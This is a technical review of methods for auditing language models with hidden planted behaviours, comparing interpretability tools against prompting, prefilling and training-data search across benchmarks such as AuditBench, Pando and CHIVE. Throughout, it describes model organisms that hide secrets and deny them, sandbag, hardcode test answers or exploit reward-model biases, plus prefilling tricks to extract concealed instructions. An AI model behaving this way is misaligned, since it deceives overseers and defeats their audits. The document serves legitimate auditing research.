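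Scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes messages as the user, worked well on models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everybody else normally. The default agent rarely discovered this behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. In the sampled messages, the user often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. The agent then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

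The scaffolded tools have an advantage over plain chat because one call can return 100 responses from the target, and some of their uplift may come from these extra responses. A fairer comparison would give the default agent a helper that asks 100 ordinary questions at a time.

The way a model was trained affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models planted with documents and trained with SFT, but in only 22.2% on models planted with conversations and trained with KTO. On that hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups planted with documents, but its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the other two groups. Anyone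 who tested it only on models planted with documents would greatly overestimate its overall success rate.

The five white-box tools helped only on the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They changed it by less than one percentage point on models planted with conversations and trained with SFT, and lowered it by almost 4 points on KTO-trained models. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best, each beating the default on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But a tool with no effect would do at least that well about 40% of the time if it had an even chance of beating the default on each behaviour. SAEs and the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens, helped little on any group.

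The SAE result applies to a setup in which the agent received a fixed list of features that were active on 50 general prompts and could not request features for its own conversations. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of a particular law, the relevant features may not be active on those prompts. In Anthropic's omelette example, by contrast, the researchers looked at the features while the model was misbehaving.

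Honesty steering can also help. Wang and colleagues audited 163 versions of a smaller Llama model, each with one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Their agent's reports were scored from 1 to 5. Honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and SAE features all raised scores for the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered them by 0.21 for a bias about the patient's age. A tool's average score across several behaviours can therefore depend heavily on which ones the builders chose to plant.

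### Why useful evidence does not always help the agent

AuditBench also tested each tool without an agent, by running the tool on a fixed set of prompts and asking a language model whether the output revealed the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's results. AuditBench calls this the tool-to-agent gap and identifies three causes.

Agents often underuse their tools. They ignored text completion in most runs and used prefilling badly, often making the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to decide whether and how to use a tool. Agents with the ordinary version of text completion succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-planted behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably uncovered.

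A noisy tool can also distract an agent from methods that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as default agents did, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. As a result, they found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering also distracted agents, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

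An agent may have the right evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. On a model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never checked whether the model was writing answers into its code. Agents can also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

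These causes call for different remedies. A tool's maker can fix under-use by having the tool run automatically, and can reduce noise with better filtering. Failure to form a hypothesis may become less common as agents improve, so testers should repeat a game when a stronger agent becomes available.

The text that accompanies a tool can also change an agent's results. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, scored from 1 to 10. They gave Petri's auditor, the model that invents the scenarios, records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. Scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper about the benchmark produced most of the same effect. Giving it a real codebase as inspiration lowered the scores of two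 pairs, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither the records nor the codebase had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours the team tested.

An agent with an SAE tool receives both the features and an explanation of what they are. To separate the effects of the two, a tester could add a placebo group whose agents get the same explanation but features from a model with a different planted behaviour. If agents with the real features succeeded more often than the placebo group, that would be evidence that the features themselves helped.

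### Checking a single SAE success

The best result for SAEs in *AuditBench* comes from a model that is sceptical of AI regulation whenever somebody mentions a specific law. This behaviour was planted with documents, and the model was trained with SFT. The default agent discovered the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 of 16 when it had the SAE tool. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it then noticed that the model opposed regulation of AI but not of other industries.

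Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a difference. There were nine successes in 32 runs. If the tool had no effect, every way of distributing those nine successes among the runs would be equally likely. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k items from n, the probability that at least eight fall among the 16 SAE runs is:

[C(16, 8) × C(16, 1) + C(16, 9) × C(16, 0)] / C(32, 9) = 217,360 / 28,048,800 ≈ 0.0077

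Counting equally extreme results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.016. That would be fairly good evidence if the comparison were chosen in advance.

But this case was one of 672 comparisons with the default (twelve tools on 56 models). If no tool had any effect, up to about ten of these could still be expected to have a p-value this low, half of them in the tool's favour. The real number would be smaller, because the difference can't be this large on models where the agent almost always or almost never succeeds, but finding one such case is still unsurprising. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.00007. The p-value of the SAE result is about 200 times that.

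Other tools did better than the SAE on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling and with scaffolded text completion. All three results pass the corrected threshold. Fisher's test also gives p = 0.016 for 15 successes against the SAE's 8, so the evidence that either scaffolded tool beats the SAE here is as strong as the evidence that the SAE beats plain chat.

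There are two further reasons for caution. This model was among the 12 that the researchers used while designing and tuning their tools, including the filter that decides which SAE features the agent sees, so it isn't a held-out test. The March post also illustrated the SAE's success with a different version of the model, trained with KTO, on which the default agent had never succeeded. However, the features were clearly relevant and the agent acted on them, so pure luck is less likely than the corrected threshold alone would suggest.

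A small replication would settle much of this. A tester would name the model and the tool in advance, then run the agent 16 more times with the SAE and 16 more times without it. A second result of 8 against 1 would again have a p-value of 0.016, but it would need no correction because there would be only one comparison. With 32 new runs in each condition and the same success rates, the p-value would be about 0.0002. Either result would apply only to this model. To claim that SAEs help agents find opposition to AI regulation in general, the tester would have to plant the behaviour in several new models, using different training data, and count each model as a single observation.

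## Comparing internal tools with prompting and training-data search

Even if a replication confirms that agents do better with an SAE, the improvement may not come from access to the model's internals. Slightly different prompts might have elicited the same behaviour, or the SAE's builder might have trained it on the documents used to plant the behaviour. To rule out these explanations, a tester has to compare the SAE with good prompting and with a search of the training data.

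### The elicitation confounder

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "elicitation confounder" for the problem that prompting alone could reveal the behaviour a white-box tool is supposed to find. A team with an SAE may then succeed only because the SAE suggested a question that any other team could have asked.

They also derive a limit on how much a tool can add. Suppose somebody wants to predict a model's yes-or-no decision Y on a new input X. They have D, a set of earlier inputs and decisions; V, the model's own explanation; and W, the output of a white-box tool. Let Acc* be the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with X and the information listed in brackets. Then:

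0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for somebody who already has D, V and X. The gain can't be negative because a predictor can always ignore the tool. The best strategy is to guess the more probable decision, so the tool can improve accuracy only by changing that probability. Pinsker's inequality limits the average change, which gives the upper limit on the gain. If the model's explanation already states its whole rule, the tool adds no information and the gain is zero. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information, or about 0.007 bits.

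The bound is more useful as an argument than as a measurement. A yes-or-no decision contains at most 0.69 nats, so the formula allows a gain of 59 percentage points, although someone who starts by guessing can gain only 50. The bound also assumes perfect predictors. A real agent can benefit from a tool that adds no information in this sense, if the tool shows something the agent could have worked out from D but didn't.

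### Pando

To measure what tools add in practice, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make decisions by secret rules. The models decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each input gives values for ten named fields, such as a car's brand, condition and price. Each rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of these fields.

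A third of the models learned only to answer yes or no. Another third also learned to explain their answers faithfully, by naming the fields their rule used. The rest made their decisions by one rule but explained them by another that used none of the same fields.

For each model, every method used the same ten inputs and decisions. GPT-5.1 read these, along with the output of at most one tool, and wrote the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs, and the score was the share of its answers that matched the model's. The prompting method, a form of prefilling, made the model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". Two methods used gradients to estimate how strongly each field influenced the choice between yes and no. One of them, RelP (relevance patching), changes how the gradient calculation passes back through the layers. Circuit tracing produces attribution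 graphs, which Anthropic used to check its NLA's account of the rigged sum.

The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Prompting for an explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
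| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| None, with a decision-tree search instead of GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When explanations were faithful, prompting matched or beat every internal method. When explanations were absent or misleading, gradient methods improved the agent's result by roughly 3 to 5 points over using the ten decisions alone. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any of the three conditions. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Because every method was tested on the same models and decisions, comparing them model by model would be more precise.

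The last row weakens the case for gradients. Its method tries 200,000 decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten decisions and takes a majority vote. It doesn't use the model's internals, yet with misleading explanations it was practically as accurate as RelP. It has an unfair advantage because it searches only decision trees, which is the form the rules take. Still, its score suggests that GPT-5.1 missed some of the information in the ten decisions, and that part of RelP's gain may have come from making up for this.

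Gradients helped the agent identify the right fields more than they helped it predict decisions. Without explanations, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. Accuracy rose much less because an agent that has the right fields but the wrong thresholds still makes many wrong predictions. When both agents had only three decisions instead of ten, RelP's lead over the agent with no tool was about 10 points, so gradients may be most useful when an auditor can ask few questions.

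### Why most of the tools did not help

Zhong and colleagues looked for the cause in 80 of the car models. They used each tool's output to score the importance of every field, then measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which field it was, what value it had, and whether the rule used it. Whether the rule used the field accounted for 56% of the variation with RelP, 2% with the logit lens, and no more than about 2% with any of the SAE tools. Which field it was accounted for 3% with RelP and 47% with the logit lens.

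For example, one model had learned to say yes to any used car. On an advertisement for a used BMW, RelP gave its highest score to the car's condition. An SAE tool listed features for the condition of goods, but also for BMWs, model years and car safety. These features are active because the advertisement mentions such things, whether or not they affect the model's answer, so an agent reading the list can't tell which one matters.

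The analysis is a little harsh on SAEs because it finds the features for each field by searching their automatic descriptions, so a feature with a bad label would not be counted. Gemma Scope's SAEs were also trained on the original Gemma, not the fine-tuned copies. The researchers tried mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning, which might have kept the activations closer to those the SAEs were trained on, but this didn't significantly help. A simple extra test could run each tool on the original Gemma with the same input and subtract the result, which should remove much of what comes from the advertisement alone.

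Using the existing tools better may not achieve much more. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator. The best version was only one or two points more accurate than RelP, and Claude Code found no new kind of useful signal.

These are small models with artificial rules, and their inputs list every relevant field by name. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail under such easy conditions are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This argument is only partly convincing, because the conditions aren't equally easy for every tool. An SAE might learn the concept of "flattery" from ordinary text, but it wouldn't learn an arbitrary rule such as "used, and under $40,000". Gradient methods had an advantage because the researchers knew which decision they wanted to explain, which auditors often don't. Some evidence suggests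 that the negative result isn't limited to artificial rules. In an Anthropic Fellows Program project on unexpected behaviours found in the wild, agents with activation-reading tools predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than agents that only read the transcript.

### Secrets that prompting can reveal

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared tools on models that conceal a fact instead of a rule. They trained three families of models:

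- Secret word. The model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Hidden instruction. The prompt contains an encoded instruction, such as "reply in Polish", which the model follows but won't reveal.
- User's gender. The model answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.

The auditor was a smaller model that was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess it from one exchange and the output of one tool. On ordinary questions, where the answers contained clues, the logit lens and SAEs improved its guesses in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original model, before it had learned the secret. These readings generally didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, which supports the result. The exception was the hidden instruction, which the original model could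 already partly decode.

Black-box methods did best on questions that asked for the secret directly. Prefilling the answer with words such as "My secret is:", or having the model write the user's next message, gave success rates above 90% for hidden instructions and gender. The white-box tools helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. Nearly every method failed on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Prefilling worked better when the question asked for the word in another language.

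These secrets may be too easy to extract for us to learn much from the results about well-concealed ones. Cywiński and colleagues concede that an ordinary conversation of several turns might have been enough to extract them. The main argument for white-box tools concerns models whose secrets good prompting can't extract, so a test should include some of those models.

The experiment also shows how a model organism can make white-box tools look better than they are. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret even when it was irrelevant, and white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as many unrelated examples to the training data. An auditor who reads that a tool found a planted secret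 should therefore check how narrow the training was.

### When the tool has seen the training data

A tool can also succeed because it was trained on data that contains the answer. In the auditing game with Claude 3.5 Haiku, searching the training data worked as well as the SAE on one important query. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and data search were both key when agents played the same game. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, those agents succeeded only with an SAE trained on the data used to make the model organism, and failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents about reward-model biases.

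One plausible reason is that the SAE worked as a complicated search engine, with active features leading the agent to the documents that produced them. Another is that a concept must appear often in the data before an SAE learns a feature for it. Either would limit the SAE's use in a real audit, where the cause of a behaviour may be very rare in the data or spread over many texts. The agents' success rates also call for some caution, because the researchers developed the agents on the same game.

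Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this help in 2026. They trained an NLA and an SAE for the same Claude model, using only general text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the investigator had to establish in its report that the model knew of its biases as a documented fact about reward models, not just list odd habits.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the NLA on the response, and some of its descriptions identified the habit as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for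 the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably help in any condition.

When agents could search the training data, the results depended on which data they had. NLAs also helped agents that could search all of it. Agents that had only the collection containing the invented documents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA didn't help these agents and, if anything, distracted them. Agents with the full data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected the problem to be.

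This is the best evidence so far that a tool can reveal a hidden motive without help from training data, but the test was partly confounded. The describing half of the NLA started as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already contained what the organism had learned from the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out this knowledge. If so, the NLA may be partly a new way of eliciting what the model knows, which would bring back the elicitation confounder in another form. The phrase "known reward model biases" could come from the activation or from the NLA's own weights.

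Two further experiments could separate these possibilities. The researchers could run the same NLA on activations from the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. If its output still mentioned reward-model biases, the activations would not be the source. They could also initialize an NLA from the ordinary model and run it on the organism's activations. This second experiment looks feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, though they haven't studied this carefully.

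Anthropic also made the organism, built the tool and ran the test. The researchers read activations at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models, and an outside auditor wouldn't have known which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable because the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but it favours tools like theirs. They tuned the automatic grader on 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand, and then left it unchanged. An independent group should repeat the test with enough runs to compare such low success rates. Even with 40 runs per condition, five successes against one would give a p-value of about 0.20.

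Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. At least 85% of the runs with an NLA still failed, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

### Comparing two models

Developers often want to compare two versions of a model to find out what has changed, which is called model diffing. SAEs seem well suited to this because they don't need labelled examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported that SAEs were cheaper and more reliable than language models for analysing large collections of text, including models' responses.

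*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares an adapted version of that method with an improved language-model baseline. Both use only the two models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts. In the SAE method, a third model with an SAE processes the responses, and the features whose activity differs most between the two sets of responses become hypotheses such as "model A uses more tables". The SAE method therefore doesn't use the internals of either model being compared. In the baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, and the method groups similar differences and summarises each group.

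A language-model judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, it decided whether the hypothesis applied and, if so, whether it named the right model:

frequency = pairs where the hypothesis applies / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it names the right model / pairs where it applies

A single score that combines how often a hypothesis applies with how often it is right can be misleading. A hypothesis that applies to 4% of pairs and is always right has a net score of 4 points (4 right minus 0 wrong). One that applies to every pair and is right 52% of the time also scores 4 (52 minus 48), but it is almost useless for telling the models apart.

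The SAE method and the baseline had similar accuracy and frequency in three comparisons. In one, both found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the baseline detected that its average response had also shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. In another, between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both found that the newer version used more tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The SAE method described this change as more pipe and hyphen characters, while the baseline described it as using tables to organise information. The SAE method was better at detecting an increase in mathematical notation, so the two methods may complement each other.

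The third comparison used the model from Cywiński and colleagues that assumes its user is a woman. Both methods missed the assumption and reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. The model never stated the assumption in response to these prompts, few of which gave it any reason to. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. But prefilling had revealed the same kind of secret in over 90% of trials, although the auditor in those trials knew it was looking for a gender. So the choice of prompts may have mattered more than the lack of internal access.

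A comparison on the *AuditBench* models also favours a black-box baseline. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a white-box method that isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It worked much better than earlier methods when the hidden behaviours had been planted by training on documents, but hardly worked when they had been planted by training on conversations. A black-box method matched it by exaggerating the differences between the output probabilities of the fine-tuned model and a reference model. The black-box method also worked without the original model, using a model prompted to behave safely as the reference.

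### The comparisons a fair test should include

A tester who wants to credit a tool's success to the model's internals needs to rule out several simpler explanations:

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same investigator with the same number of queries and the best available prompting, including prefilling and automated sets of varied prompts | Questioning alone reveals the behaviour |
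| A language model or simple algorithm that reads the same responses | The responses already contained the evidence |
| A data search without the tool, and a version of the tool trained without the planted data | The tool works as a search engine |
| The same tool applied to the model before the behaviour was planted | The tool responds to the topic of the prompt |
| A version of the tool that starts from the original model's weights | The secret comes from the tool's own weights |
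| Model organisms trained with plenty of unrelated data | Narrow training left unnatural traces |

Testers should measure the tool's uplift against the best of these alternatives. An SAE that does better than plain chat but worse than prefilling may still interest researchers, but an auditor would do better to use prefilling. Testers should also run each tool with and without access to the training data, since the NLA audit shows that the results can depend on that access.

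The comparison should also account for compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage of NLA training alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 GPU-hours. A fair test would let the investigator without an NLA use as much compute to question the model. If the auditor expects to examine many similar models and one NLA works for all of them, the tester can divide the training compute among those audits.

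## Checking whether results hold beyond planted behaviours

A tool can beat all of these alternatives only because of how researchers planted the behaviour. The fine-tuning texts usually all concern that behaviour, whereas developers train ordinary models on a vast mixture of texts, and an unwanted behaviour may arise without any set of texts devoted to it. Concentrated training can leave traces in a model's activations that a natural behaviour would not, as happened with the first secret-word models. It could also damage the model, so that a tool responds to the damage instead of the behaviour.

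### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had learned to give bad advice, for instance on investments. Six kept a secret word, and one had acquired a love of cats from nothing but lists of numbers. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of random web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

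δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

Although the passages were unrelated to the planted behaviours, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens translated from δ were relevant to the fine-tuning data at the most revealing position. Steering with δ also produced text related to that data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered cat organism offered "a cozy cat coffee".

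An agent that received these readings and could ask both models five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of organisms. The best agent without the readings did so for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. This test was lenient, since naming the topic of the false facts was enough. When a detailed answer was required, the success rates were 30% with the readings and 1% without them.

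Minder and colleagues think the cause is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking all the time, even on text about something else. To test this, they rescaled δ to a direction d of length 1 and reset the organism's activations along d to the original model's values:

h′ = h(after) − ((h(after) − h(before))·d)d

This raised the loss on the fine-tuning texts in all three models. On ordinary text it lowered the loss in two of the three, as expected if the constant bias towards baking is overfitting. In the third model, fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that resetting almost any direction did some harm.

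Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so a tool that finds planted behaviours by detecting a constant bias may have nothing to detect in a natural case. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade never rose above the level for naming the broad subject. However, one model also learned the false facts less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

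### The Model Organism Lottery

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. The study planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

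The researchers planted each quirk with invented documents, example conversations, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. They tried each of the three with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, giving six methods. The seventh method, the most realistic, was possible because OLMo's developers have published its training data. The researchers altered or added less than 2.5% of the preference pairs, then repeated the whole preference-training stage.

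This produced 61 organisms. The researchers made 96 more by distillation, training a clean copy of one model on answers generated by an organism built on the other.

A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the variants of each quirk showed it at similar rates. In OLMo, these rates were roughly 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. *AuditBench*, where success also depended on the training method, did not match its models in this way.

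Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, mostly on the difference between an organism and its original model. They listed SAEs as one of the four tools in an earlier version of the paper, but left them out of the main results in the revised version because SAEs gave little valid signal.

Even at matched rates, the results varied widely with the training method, the quirk, the base model and how the researchers generated the training data. The table shows how often an investigator that didn't know the quirk could identify it with an activation oracle.

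| Organisms | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained directly | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, quirk inserted into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| All distilled from trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Distilled from organisms trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from organisms trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a distilled organism is harder to interpret because its teacher's text is ordinary in style, whereas the usual fine-tuning texts are odd. The realistic method gave the lowest or second-lowest score for activation oracles and steering on nearly every quirk. Otherwise, the ranking of methods varied by quirk and often between the two base models. Three runs with differently ordered training data gave similar results for the cake quirk, so chance in training is probably not the main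 cause of these differences.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the advice from Minder and colleagues. Matching the strength of the behaviour may explain some of the disagreement. Szablewski and colleagues also disclose that about 36% of the conversations in one of their sources of unrelated data were duplicates, which may explain some of it too.

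The models are very small and the quirks harmless, so the percentages won't carry over to a frontier model. But an evaluator who tested the oracle on only one kind of model organism could have reported almost any level of success, depending on which kind they chose.

### Damaged organisms

An organism may be harder to read because training damaged it, not because it is more realistic. According to *your model organisms might be fried*, existing organisms follow instructions less well than their original models, have less coherent preferences and sometimes produce broken reasoning. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models are very incoherent when asked the same question repeatedly, while frontier models score highly on coherence. The damage isn't always severe. For example, the organism that prints a section sign scored only slightly below its original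 model on capability benchmarks, though Donnelly and colleagues found that its answers had become much shorter.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that damage to a model's general abilities can make a tool look worse than it is. They re-examined 19 of the *Lottery* organisms and found that the logit lens revealed more in those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). They also retrained 80 of the Pando models, whose published versions had kept only 86% of the original model's chat-quality score. Retraining with DPO recovered much of the loss, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

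The pattern was mixed in their own medical organisms. The Jacobian lens revealed more in organisms with a racial bias if they had kept more medical accuracy, but less in organisms with a gender bias if they had kept more chat quality. These are correlations, so the training method could be affecting both how much performance the organisms lost and how much the lens revealed. They are still a good reason not to use difficulty as a measure of realism.

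Wang and colleagues also advise against routinely mixing in chat data. In all six of their comparisons, it made the organism's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, for instance because the organism used more bullet points. They prefer to blend the two sets of weights after training:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

A model organism with an age bias showed the bias about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but its general abilities were closer to the original model's at q = 0.8. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias was too rare to count as planted.

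### Audits that erase the behaviour

Fine-tuning was the most useful method in the sandbagging game, but it can remove the behaviour under investigation. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, found that even fine-tuning on unrelated text stopped the sandbagging in most model organisms built to earlier designs. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a similar test on two published models, in which the planted behaviour faded and scores on a science benchmark recovered as harmless training continued, though this was a single run.

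Removing the sandbagging counts as success if the aim is to recover a hidden ability, but the result can be badly misleading if the aim is to get the model to reveal its behaviour, because honesty training can make a model confess to behaviour that the same training has removed. Suppose a model organism obeys a hidden instruction on 80 of 100 prompts and confesses on one. After honesty training, it obeys on 10 and confesses on 60, but it obeyed on only six of the prompts where it confessed, so the other 54 confessions are false.

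Testers should measure the planted behaviour again after applying any method that changes the weights, and count a confession only if the model did what it confesses to. They should also be cautious about successes, because a behaviour that disappears after a few dozen steps of unrelated training was probably shallow, and one that developed over months of ordinary training might survive the same treatment.

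### Explaining natural behaviours

Researchers can avoid planting behaviours altogether. *Would this change your answer?*, the Anthropic Fellows project mentioned earlier, introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that collects unexpected behaviours from ordinary models and tests their causes by editing the prompt. Although the true list of causes is unknown, researchers can check whether an edit changes the behaviour.

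One case began with a request to explain some animation code, which included this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

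CHIVE finds such cases by sampling 30 responses to each prompt, with most prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then picks out unexpected behaviours and runs about 10 to 15 experiments on each. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the explanation for each behaviour.

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that an edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, false if it was at most 15, and discarded anything in between. The renaming changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. With 30 responses per condition, the standard error of a difference is up to 13 points, so an edit with no effect would almost never produce a measured change of 50 points. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit the investigator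 had thought worth trying.

A predictor agent then read the original transcript and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to one tool:

- With the activation oracle, it chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about the activations there.
- With the NLA, it chose up to 32 tokens per call and received a description of the activation at each.
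- With the SAE, it also chose up to 32 tokens, and received the 15 most active features at each with their automatic descriptions.

The table gives the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
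| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool gave any uplift, and Gemini did considerably worse with two of them. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. It also didn't change when the team varied the number of calls or tokens, or when Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool. The team had little reason to want this outcome, since its members had helped to build both activation oracles and NLAs.

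### Why the tools did not help

The researchers attribute this result to outputs that usually mention both the cause and the effect but almost never connect them. Among 479 true claims, the NLA descriptions that the predictor read stated the causal link for only three (0.6%). Reading the descriptions of every token in the transcript would have raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the transcript.

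The NLA's descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma had to fill in the name of a streaming channel that the user hadn't given, and it wrote "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions kept mentioning famous streamers. The predictor wrongly became more confident that changing the default would have no effect. With the NLA, predictions generally shifted towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

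This also helps explain why the same tools do better on planted behaviours. A model that hides the word "gold" may have "gold" active in a conversation where nobody has mentioned it, so an agent can look for concepts that don't belong. In the random-number case, the cause was in the prompt, and a list of active concepts would include parameter names along with everything else in the code.

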